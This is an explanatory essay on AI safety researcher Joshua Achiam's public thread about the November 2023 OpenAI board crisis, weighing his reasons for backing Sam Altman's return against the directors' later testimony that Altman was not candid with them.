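# Joshua Achiam's public response to the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

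## The dismissal, the staff letter and Achiam's place at OpenAI

Joshua Achiam is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2017 to July 2026. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then signed an open letter demanding his return (the staff letter), and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Achiam signed, though not immediately, and on 24 November he explained why in 25 posts on X (the November thread). Achiam (2023) writes that four years earlier he had firmly opposed any commercialisation of AI. One might therefore have expected him to side with the board, and his reasons for signing bear on whether the staff had good grounds for backing Altman against the directors whose job was to oversee him.

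### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk among its founders. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

By 2019 the founders had decided that the work would cost billions of dollars, mostly for computing power and people. A charity has no shares to sell, so they set up a company underneath it and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and everything above the cap would belong to the charity (OpenAI, 2019).

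The charity's directors (the nonprofit board) controlled the company. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that its duty to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those who did had no vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might pull apart. In most companies, shareholders who dislike a board's decision can replace the board. OpenAI's investors could not. Microsoft had put in about $13 billion and, as Confino (2023) reported during the crisis, still had no power to tell the directors what to do. (OpenAI has since replaced this structure with a foundation and a company called OpenAI Group.)

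Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the chairman and president; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier that year.

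Those departures mattered because the bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. On a board of six, a majority is four. Without Altman and Brockman, the three independent directors could reach four votes only if Sutskever joined them.

### From the announcement to Microsoft's offer

Around noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman of his dismissal on a video call, after giving him a few minutes' notice. The public heard about half an hour later. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It added that his conduct had hindered the board in its responsibilities and that the directors had lost confidence in him, but it gave no example of anything he had misstated or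 held back.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Brockman was "shocked and saddened" by the board's action. He left within a few hours, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* reported that he was gone by late afternoon. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

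The announcement was worded so vaguely that people could suspect almost anything, including fraud. An internal memo, which soon leaked to the press, ruled out some of these suspicions by stating that the dismissal had not been a response to "malfeasance". This helped Altman more than it helped the board, because staff now knew that he had not committed a grave offence but still did not know why he had been dismissed.

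Talks about Altman's return began almost immediately. Fortune (2023) collected reports that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and reinstate him, that the chief strategy officer had told employees on Saturday night he was optimistic, and that Murati and other executives wanted the directors to leave as part of any deal. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board gave the interim post to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

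Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman their own new AI research group, with Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor joining them. It also assured OpenAI's employees that it would have jobs for all of them. The staff could now threaten to leave together and keep working for Altman with mostly the same colleagues, whereas before the offer anyone who resigned in protest faced having to look for work.

### The staff letter

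The letter appeared on Monday 20 November. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. It is addressed to the board, and nearly all of it concerns the board's conduct:

- The way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman had put the company's work at risk and "undermined our mission and company".
- They had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests for specific facts.
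- They had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati within two days against the company's interests.
- They had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

The signatories concluded from this that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They demanded that all the current directors resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman be reinstated. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board.

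The employees wrote that they "may choose to resign" and move to Microsoft, but two sentences later that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. A person could therefore sign without having firmly decided to leave, and the directors could not tell how many would go.

The letter contains a complaint that the board had not substantiated its charge that Altman lacked candour, but no claim that he had been honest with the board. Someone with no view on his honesty could have signed it in good conscience, believing that directors who dismiss a chief executive owe the staff an explanation.

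The remark about destroying the company is the most damaging item on the list and the hardest to judge, since the letter gives neither the speaker nor the context. It sounded outrageous to people whose jobs were at stake, but it was not clearly a misreading of OpenAI's own rules. The 2019 papers had given the charter priority over everyone's financial interests, and OpenAI had said then that it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, with reduced or no payouts to investors, to avoid a dangerous race. Directors who took those commitments literally could believe that the mission might in some circumstances require the company's end. But the board had given the staff no evidence that November 2023 was such a circumstance.

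Neowin's copy of the letter had nearly 500 signatures, from a staff of about 770. Silicon Republic found 599 names on a published version when about 700 people had already signed, so the public copies lagged behind the real count. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730 signatures on Monday, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of that day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* later gave the total as Sutskever plus 738 others. The final counts differ slightly, but each is about 96 or 97% of the company.

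So many signatures show how isolated the board was, but they are much weaker evidence of what any one signatory believed. Staff had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Their colleagues were also watching, and many must have wanted the company to survive.

Sutskever is the clearest case of someone who signed the letter without endorsing Altman's candour. He had voted for the dismissal on Friday, and on Monday he signed the letter demanding his own resignation. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote that day in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), but he did not say that the charges against Altman had been wrong. Testifying in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

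### The deal of 21 and 22 November

Sutskever's change of heart did not by itself undo the vote, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the four directors left after Altman and Brockman had gone. On Tuesday the Irish Times described the three as resolute and ready to test whether employees would really quit, while some of OpenAI's investors looked into legal action to force a reversal. Shear, the new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

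The directors settled late that evening in California (22 November UTC). In a post that Willison (2023) preserved, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board of Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

This fell somewhat short of the letter's demands. D'Angelo, one of the four who had dismissed Altman, kept his board seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained his seat, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. After Altman formally returned, he and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee".

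The nonprofit board had always had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it could not make 700 people work for someone else. Without them, little of the company would have been left for the board to control.

### Where Achiam stood

Achiam had been an OpenAI employee for nearly six years at the time of the board crisis, and was a researcher, not an executive or a director. He joined as an intern in 2017. The Verge's trial update *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* puts his start in the summer, while Local News Matters, covering the same May 2026 testimony, gives September. Both report that he became a full-time employee that December. He worked on safety research. OpenAI then had about 50 people. In another Verge update, *Josh Achiam described what it was like to work at OpenAI*, he compares it to an extension of a university graduate lab.

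Achiam's field was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. He worked mostly on safe exploration, the problem of letting such a system try things out without doing damage. Outside OpenAI, students of the subject were most likely to know him from *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free online course. Its author note lists him as the main developer and describes him as a research scientist on OpenAI's safety team and a doctoral student at Berkeley. He finished the doctorate in 2021, according to his personal website, *Just Josh*.

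At a staff meeting during those years, Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, said that he wanted to pursue AGI faster by going his own way. Achiam told him that a race for AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues later gave Achiam a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." This account comes from Achiam's own testimony in Musk's lawsuit, as Local News Matters reported it. In that testimony, he spoke strongly in OpenAI's favour and agreed under questioning that his equity had been worth more than $10 million. Even so, the trophy suggests that colleagues knew him early on as someone who would argue with powerful people about safety.

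Nothing indicates that Achiam took part in the dismissal or the negotiations. Altman thanked 17 members of the leadership team by first name in the message on his return. Achiam's name is not among them, though the list ends with "and many more". Achiam wrote in the November thread that he was "not privy to all of Sam's conversations". He knew Altman personally, but like most of the staff, he had to judge the board's decision from outside.

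Achiam wrote that when news of Altman's dismissal broke on Friday, he thought it quite possible that the directors had found a real problem he knew nothing about, and he held off supporting Altman. He did not say when he signed the staff letter, but it became public on Monday and its demands lapsed with Tuesday night's agreement, so he probably held back for about three or four days.

Other safety staff also hesitated or never signed. Gizmodo examined a copy of the letter with 702 names and found that several people who had worked on safety or policy were missing. They included Jan Leike, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. Their absence is not strong evidence of dissent. The shared document used to collect names had reportedly crashed, so some names may have been added late,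 and Leike had publicly called on the board to resign.

No known post by Achiam dates from 17 to 22 November, although a deleted or little-noticed one could exist. His known explanation is the November thread, which he began at 01:37 UTC on 24 November (Thursday evening in California). By then the agreement to bring Altman back was about two days old, so the thread cannot have contributed to it.

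## Why Achiam supported Altman's return

Achiam opened his November thread by saying that, on AI safety, Altman had been "far from perfect" as chief executive but much better than most alternatives. He never said which alternatives he meant. Only the last three of the 25 posts were about the dismissal. In most of the others, he argued that Altman had made AI safer by putting it in the public's hands, a policy Achiam had once strongly opposed.

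In the second post, Achiam discloses that he worked at OpenAI and stood to gain financially, and says readers could take his thoughts "with a grain of salt". He promises to focus on what outsiders could observe. He mostly does this when discussing safety, since anyone could use ChatGPT or read Altman's public statements, but his main evidence on honesty is private conversation, which outsiders couldn't observe.

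### A change of mind about commercialisation

In 2019 Achiam was "a strong 'No'" whenever colleagues discussed selling AI. He feared what the incentives would do to the company and to the safety of any AGI it deployed. He argued for pure scientific research, and thought researchers should remove most of the danger from AGI before anyone used it for almost anything. He also wanted the public to have a substantial say in how people used and governed AGI, but admits he had no real answer for how everyone could give input on a technology that only a few people understood.

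That difficulty probably explains much of his change of mind. A laboratory that keeps its systems in-house until they are safe can't easily get informed input from people who have never used them. Achiam's two wishes of 2019 therefore conflicted, and by 2023 he had in effect given up the first to get more of the second. He doesn't put it this way, and an outsider can't rule out that his financial stake helped. But he could have reasoned his way from the old position to the new one without it.

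Achiam was also suspicious of Altman and Brockman in those years, and often argued with them about safety, governance and incentives. At a company office hours in 2020, he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing something was a terrible idea. He writes that a normal chief executive would have fired him for it, and should have. Altman took him seriously and asked for his advice. Achiam worried for a long time that he was in trouble, but he now doubts that Altman even noticed the disrespect.

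This is decent evidence that Altman could take blunt criticism from a much more junior researcher. It is weaker evidence that he acted on it, because Achiam doesn't say whether the release changed or went ahead. Achiam doesn't name the product either. It may have been the API, which opened that year and lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. If so, Achiam had attacked one of the two releases he praises most in the thread.

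### Safety as a negotiation

Achiam writes that when people ask him what safety is, he says something like "safety is a negotiation between stakeholders about acceptable risk". He counts everyone affected by a technology as a stakeholder, and says they can take part only if they know there is something to negotiate. He says there are degrees of risk, and that people will find some outcomes acceptable and others not. He denies that there is a single level of safety above which everything is fine.

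If safety is a negotiation, keeping the public in the dark is itself unsafe. The argument for Altman then goes roughly as follows (the numbering is not Achiam's):

1. How safe an AI system is depends on whether the people it affects accept its risks.
2. AGI will affect everyone, so everyone is a party to the negotiation.
3. People can't negotiate over a technology they don't know about.
4. The releases of the API and ChatGPT woke the world up to AGI, and they happened because of Altman.
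5. Altman neither exaggerated nor played down the risks in public, including existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future).
6. The releases did more good than harm.

Achiam concludes that Altman deserves credit for making the arrival of AGI safer. He adds that OpenAI's safety teams were a real and costly commitment, and that he felt more relaxed about the future because the public was now watching.

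The third premise is hard to dispute and gives the argument much of its appeal. By late 2023 legislators and schools were arguing about chatbots, a debate that years of research papers had not started. Critics dispute the first, fourth and fifth premises more.

Half of the first premise is ordinary safety engineering. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and places this definition in a tradition that includes William Lowrance's 1976 work on acceptable risk. Achiam's definition puts more weight on who accepts the risk. But people can accept a risk they have misjudged. If a whole town agrees to drive over a bridge that is about to fall, they are still in danger. So the negotiation produces safety only when the parties have a fairly accurate idea of the danger, which is why the fifth premise is so important. Achiam's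 safety argument requires Altman to have been honest with the public, whether or not he was honest with his board.

Knowing about a technology also doesn't give people a say in it. In November 2023 a member of the public could refuse to use ChatGPT, or complain to a politician, but had no vote on what OpenAI trained next. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin et al., 2022), which Achiam co-wrote, suggests who accepted risks inside the company. It describes how OpenAI assessed Codex, a model that writes computer code. The assessors listed hazards and gave each one a severity, from catastrophic to minor, and a likelihood, from frequent to improbable, which together determined the response. If a catastrophic hazard might happen occasionally, operations had to stop at once. If its likelihood was only remote, upper management decided whether to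 accept it.

One example from Khlaaf and colleagues is Codex's tendency to complete buggy code with more bugs. They first rated this risk unacceptable. Controls such as security tools and extra training lowered the rating to "undesirable", at which upper management decides whether to accept the risk. To choose among controls, they recommended a rule from older industries that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, weighing the gain in safety against the cost. This fits Achiam's view that risk comes in degrees. But Khlaaf and colleagues left the final decision to managers, advised by specialists, and gave the public no role.

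In his fourth premise, Achiam writes that the public's involvement was "pretty much *only* possible" because of Altman's decisions. Altman did have a deliberate policy of gradual release. In an early 2023 interview, preserved in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he described putting out GPT-3 and then the API so as not to drop a very powerful AGI on the world all at once. He also said that the step from there to ChatGPT should have been predictable and that he had been miscalibrated about it. So although he chose to release gradually, he may not have foreseen the public awakening that Achiam thanks him for.

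Achiam also cites the public's "approximate consensus" that OpenAI's products were safe enough for everyday tasks in many domains. People could judge this from their experience with chatbots, but they had no comparable experience of AGI. Achiam himself later sounded less satisfied with the public's awareness of AI. In a January 2025 thread, which he reprints in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*, he found it "extremely strange" that more people were not aware of the changes AI was likely to bring.

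### How much danger he saw

Releasing products to learn what risks people will accept makes sense only if the mistakes are survivable. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone without warning would want the danger removed first, as Achiam did in 2019. By 2023, he had repeatedly said he thought such an outcome was very unlikely.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of these remarks in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, and Achiam checked a draft for major errors. In April 2023 Achiam called existential risk "real, even if unlikely" and wrote that AGI made several such risks more likely. He put the chance of everyone being dead within ten years at about one in a million, but gave only a loose upper bound for the next hundred years, "much less than 100%". He was more worried about accidents and human malice. For instance, people might ask a helpful AGI to solve a scientific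 problem and use the answer to build a superweapon.

Mowshowitz objected that nobody can trust their own model of the future enough to give a probability of one in a million. This seems right. To believe an estimate that low, Achiam would have to be almost certain he had not misunderstood the problem, and he was describing a technology that did not yet exist.

Achiam's essay *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety* (2022) contrasts two views of the far future. On the first, the far future depends on small things people do now, so a single error could ruin everything. On the second, the future behaves like a gas, where only the average matters, not the path of any one molecule. Achiam put himself at about 10% the first view and 90% the second. He still thought people could do a lot of harm, or shut themselves out of much of the benefit, unless they were "immensely careful".

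He meant the kind of care that engineers take. He has degrees in physics and aerospace engineering, according to *About Me* on his website. In March 2021 he wrote that if the AI field adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He thought the wholesale rejection of those practices was among the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he imagined hundreds of pages of specifications that set out how an AI should behave in each application and what error rates were tolerable.

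A physicist turned alignment researcher responded to these posts in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. Engineers building a spacecraft sensor know exactly what it must measure, in what conditions and how accurately, and they test it against detailed models. Nobody could write such a specification for an AGI whose job is to found and run a company in an industry that doesn't exist yet. The researcher still considers engineering rigour the bare minimum for AGI but has no idea how to achieve it. Mowshowitz also thinks ordinary safety practice is necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

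The criticism also applies to the November thread. Stakeholders who negotiate over acceptable risk need a rough estimate of its size. Achiam and his co-authors could make rough estimates for Codex by testing what the model could do. If nobody can do that for AGI before it is running, the public could be fully aware of AGI and still not know what it was agreeing to.

### Whether Altman was honest

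Achiam discusses Altman's integrity in four posts. He concedes that he had heard only some of Altman's conversations, but he is confident that Altman had been "fully candid" with him over many years.

Achiam then suggests why other people might have felt misled. Altman listens well and can talk fluently about a position he has just heard, and people sometimes mistake this understanding for a commitment. Suppose a researcher argues for delaying a launch, and Altman restates the reasons and agrees with them in principle. The researcher leaves expecting a delay, but on Achiam's account Altman hasn't promised one. Achiam thinks Altman uses words fairly precisely and means it both when he agrees in principle and when he says what he plans to do, but that agreeing in principle doesn't mean he plans to act.

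This could well explain complaints that Altman broke his word. It would not explain a false statement of fact or a fact he kept from the directors, and the candour charge is broad enough to cover either. Even where the explanation applies, it does not completely clear Altman. Achiam doesn't consider that a chief executive who knows people often mistake his agreement for a promise can correct them, and may find it convenient not to.

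Achiam makes one claim that others could in principle check, which is that "words from Sam" had "pretty strong predictive power about the future". This is a better test than an impression of sincerity, since anyone who had kept notes could compare what Altman said with what he did. The thread gives no examples, though, so readers have to take Achiam's word for it.

Achiam declines to endorse everything Altman says, and he thinks nobody with power should be immune to criticism. He writes that "a cult of blind loyalty is foolish" and that none of his colleagues should follow Altman uncritically. But he complains that the critics gave Altman too little credit on safety.

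### What persuaded him to sign

Two things ended Achiam's early hesitation about backing Altman. The dispute seemed to him to stem from "longstanding philosophical, personal, and political issues", with no recent event that had forced the board to act. The board also "did not make a case, at all" for its decision. He writes in the last post that this is why he felt confident signing.

Achiam already had reasons to think well of Altman, so the directors needed to give him stronger reasons not to. His second reason for supporting Altman's return is much better than his first. The lack of a proximate cause doesn't count for much by itself, because boards can lose trust in an executive slowly, through many small incidents, without a dramatic final one. A philosophical disagreement about safety might even be a proper ground for dismissal at a charity whose directors had to put its mission first.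 But if nothing forced the directors to act that Friday, they had time to prepare an explanation, which makes their silence harder to excuse.

Achiam also sets out premises that readers can dispute, which makes his reasoning easier to examine than some of the support Altman received that week. Voss (2023), whom OpenAI had recruited in 2019 as an engineer on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), posted on 21 November, before the outcome was settled. She wrote that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again", and she asked the board to consider the value that OpenAI had created for millions of people. Her testimony is sincere and comes from someone who had worked on safety, but it offers little to a reader who doesn't already share her trust.

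The staff letter was much harsher than the thread. Besides alleging incompetence and bad faith, its signatories accused the directors of lacking "care for our mission and employees", as Fung reported for CNN. Achiam makes none of these charges in the thread, and he doesn't mention Microsoft or say whether he would have left with the others. The two texts mainly share the complaint that the board had not backed up its decision. Timing probably explains some of the difference in tone, because the staff wrote the letter to put pressure on the directors, who had already given way by 24 November. But Achiam had signed the letter, including its insults and threat, and he retracts none of it in the thread.

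## Where his reasons meet the board's case

Achiam signed partly because the directors had made no case for dismissing Altman. They have since made one, in interviews and under oath, and it is stronger than most of the staff could have known in November 2023. But it addresses Achiam's thread less directly than one might expect, because he mostly defends Altman's record on safety and the directors deny that safety was why they dismissed Altman.

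### What the directors and their sources said

Toner gave her first account in December 2023, in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. She said the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI and that the problem was a lack of trust, not AI safety, but she declined to give specifics (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). On X, she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not been trying to slow its work.

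Toner gave the specifics on a podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had hampered the board by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes "outright lying". In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) quotes her as saying that all four directors who dismissed him had concluded they "just couldn't believe" what he told them.

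Much of their evidence came from Altman's executives. Before the dismissal, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the three independent directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until enough of Altman's friends had left the board.

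Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the first three by recorded video. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (Piedmont Exedra). Murati complained that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

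Altman denied being dishonest. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show whether Altman misled his board.

### Was Altman candid?

Achiam and the directors each described their own conversations with Altman, so both accounts can be true. A chief executive has little to gain by deceiving a researcher who argues with him about safety but has no power to fire him, and more to gain by managing what the directors hear. Achiam's experience is decent evidence that Altman doesn't mislead everyone, but very weak evidence against the charge that he wasn't candid with the board. Taylor's 2026 testimony that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members", reported in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s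 OpenAI Ouster*, is more relevant to that charge, but it covers only the period after the dismissal.

Achiam also suggested that people mistake Altman's understanding of their position for a commitment. This fits some of the complaints well. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever what the lie was in an episode involving Pachocki, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's 2025 account of the dismissal, that Altman had promised both men they could direct research. Perhaps Altman only sympathised with each, and each heard a promise. But if he did promise it to both, Achiam's claim that Altman does what he says he plans to do was wrong in at least this case.

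That explanation does not fit the GPT-4 safety approvals. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's account. Mistaking sympathy for commitment would not explain the difference between one approval and three. Altman may have been careless or badly briefed, but that would be a different defence from Achiam's.

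Murati described a similar case under oath. Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board. Asked whether his statement was true, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and his account differed from Altman's. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. This is good evidence that Altman gave a senior colleague false information about a safety check, though it is not conclusive proof that he lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon.

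Mowshowitz considers another allegation enough by itself to justify the dismissal. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, a rival company. Altman then reportedly told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said. If Altman misunderstood McCauley, the mistake was convenient for him. Sutskever testified that he had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported Toner's removal, so such a report might well have swayed him.

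The ChatGPT complaint is that the board was not told about the launch. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, and that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the launch, said the whole board had objected to the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her account alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with Toner's.

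This omission has a fairly innocent explanation. Altman admitted in early 2023 that he had misjudged how big a step ChatGPT would be, and he may not have thought the launch worth the board's time. That excuse is harder to apply to two other omissions in Hagey's account. Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

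Toner said on the podcast that Altman always had an innocuous explanation, for instance that someone had misinterpreted him. The directors had therefore heard something like Achiam's defence many times and had stopped believing it. They could have been wrong, since people who have lost trust in someone tend to read later mistakes as lies. But they could compare what Altman told different people, which Achiam mostly could not do.

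### Did the board owe the staff an explanation?

Secrecy made some sense before the dismissal. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever sent it in a disappearing email because he feared leaks.

The directors' silence afterwards is harder to explain. In Hagey's account, they were partly protecting Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. But Mowshowitz points out that this can't explain why they didn't give their reasons to Murati herself, whom they had just asked to run the company. She pressed them for a fuller justification and later testified that they had not followed "a process that could be trusted". At one meeting, she and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained themselves or resigned within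 30 minutes.

The directors may also have doubted that their evidence, some of which was thin, would hold up in a public fight. Sutskever wrote in the memo, for example, that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with a colleague, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Nor did he ask Kwon about the safety-board episode. "It didn't occur to me," he said of speaking to the people named in the memo. He did not withdraw his accusations, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

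Publishing the whole memo that weekend would probably have gone badly. But the directors could have answered Achiam's objection by describing just two or three well-documented incidents, such as the GPT-4 approvals, without naming Murati.

The law firm WilmerHale later examined the dismissal for a committee of the new board. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the main findings are:

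- A breakdown in trust led to the dismissal. Concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors did not.
- The old board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons.
- The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns.
- They had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

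Both sides can find support in these findings. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, so Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read too much into the last finding by taking it to mean that the board should not have dismissed Altman. WilmerHale's finding that the directors had stated their reasons accurately confirmed that they meant the candour charge, but not that the charge was true. Gerut also noted that OpenAI never explained what had caused the loss of trust, which was what the staff had wanted to know.

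The review largely supports what Achiam said about procedure. He was also right that there had been no proximate cause, as Toner's testimony confirms. He was less accurate in tracing the dispute to "philosophical, personal, and political issues". That phrase makes it sound like a difference of outlook, but the directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what their chief executive told them.

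The directors probably had no legal duty to satisfy the staff, but they needed people to keep working for OpenAI under a chief executive the board had chosen over a weekend. It was reasonable of Achiam to expect reasons in return. The lack of reasons, however, was much better evidence about the board's competence than about Altman's honesty. Achiam could sensibly conclude that these directors should not remain in charge without also concluding that Altman should lead the company.

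### What was the alternative to Altman's return?

In his first post, Achiam calls Altman's record "a huge margin better than the next-most-likely outcomes". The most likely alternative that week was a move by most of the staff to Microsoft. Others who signed the letter gave that possibility more weight than he did.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed only because she feared OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to take safety seriously. She could sign for that reason without trusting Altman. Sutskever had likewise signed to save the company. Murati wanted Altman back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him.

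Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team refused to sign the letter. One could refuse and still think the board had handled the dismissal terribly. The signers asked for the removal of the people who had tried to hold the chief executive to account, and someone who cared about that oversight might have wanted the directors to explain themselves first. Aschenbrenner was not the only safety researcher who held back. Nine people who had written one OpenAI paper on interpreting neural networks still worked there, and only five of them had signed by the time about 90% of the company had. That is a strikingly low rate, though the sample is tiny.

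Campbell, Murati and Sutskever wanted to avert OpenAI's imminent collapse, but the danger came largely from its own staff. Employees were threatening to leave, and each new signature made the threat more credible. Mowshowitz argues that the company could easily have continued under someone else if Altman had not been willing to destroy it. "Easily" seems too strong, given how little the directors had done to win over the executives. But the staff as a group had more choice than the individual signatories felt they had. Once 600 colleagues had signed, one more researcher could do little to save the company by refusing to sign.

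That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, though few employees can have known about it. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once. The merger would have put OpenAI under a company whose approach to safety Toner had praised in print, but it is doubtful that many of OpenAI's staff would have stayed.

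Sutskever's deposition also gives the context for the letter's most damaging allegation, that the directors had said destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". The executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and she stood by the point in her December 2023 interview. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. His position seems the most sensible, because the directors said they had not acted over a danger of that kind.

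### Did public release and OpenAI's safety work make AI safer?

The directors' testimony about ChatGPT is awkward for Achiam's view of safety as a public negotiation. Altman released ChatGPT without telling the nonprofit board, the one body that could have refused a risk on the public's behalf. Millions of people learned about ChatGPT from its launch, but they had no vote on whether to release it.

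This doesn't refute his claim that the releases did more good than harm. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Achiam would expect such improvement if companies learn by putting products into use. But OpenAI might have improved its methods even without releasing ChatGPT in 2022, and there is no way to test whether it would have.

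Safety and candour also overlap, although Murati agreed with Toner that her own complaint was not about safety. The GPT-4 approvals, the test in India and the legal clearance all concerned safety checks. Even with careful reviewers, a company can make bad decisions if its leader misreports what they decided.

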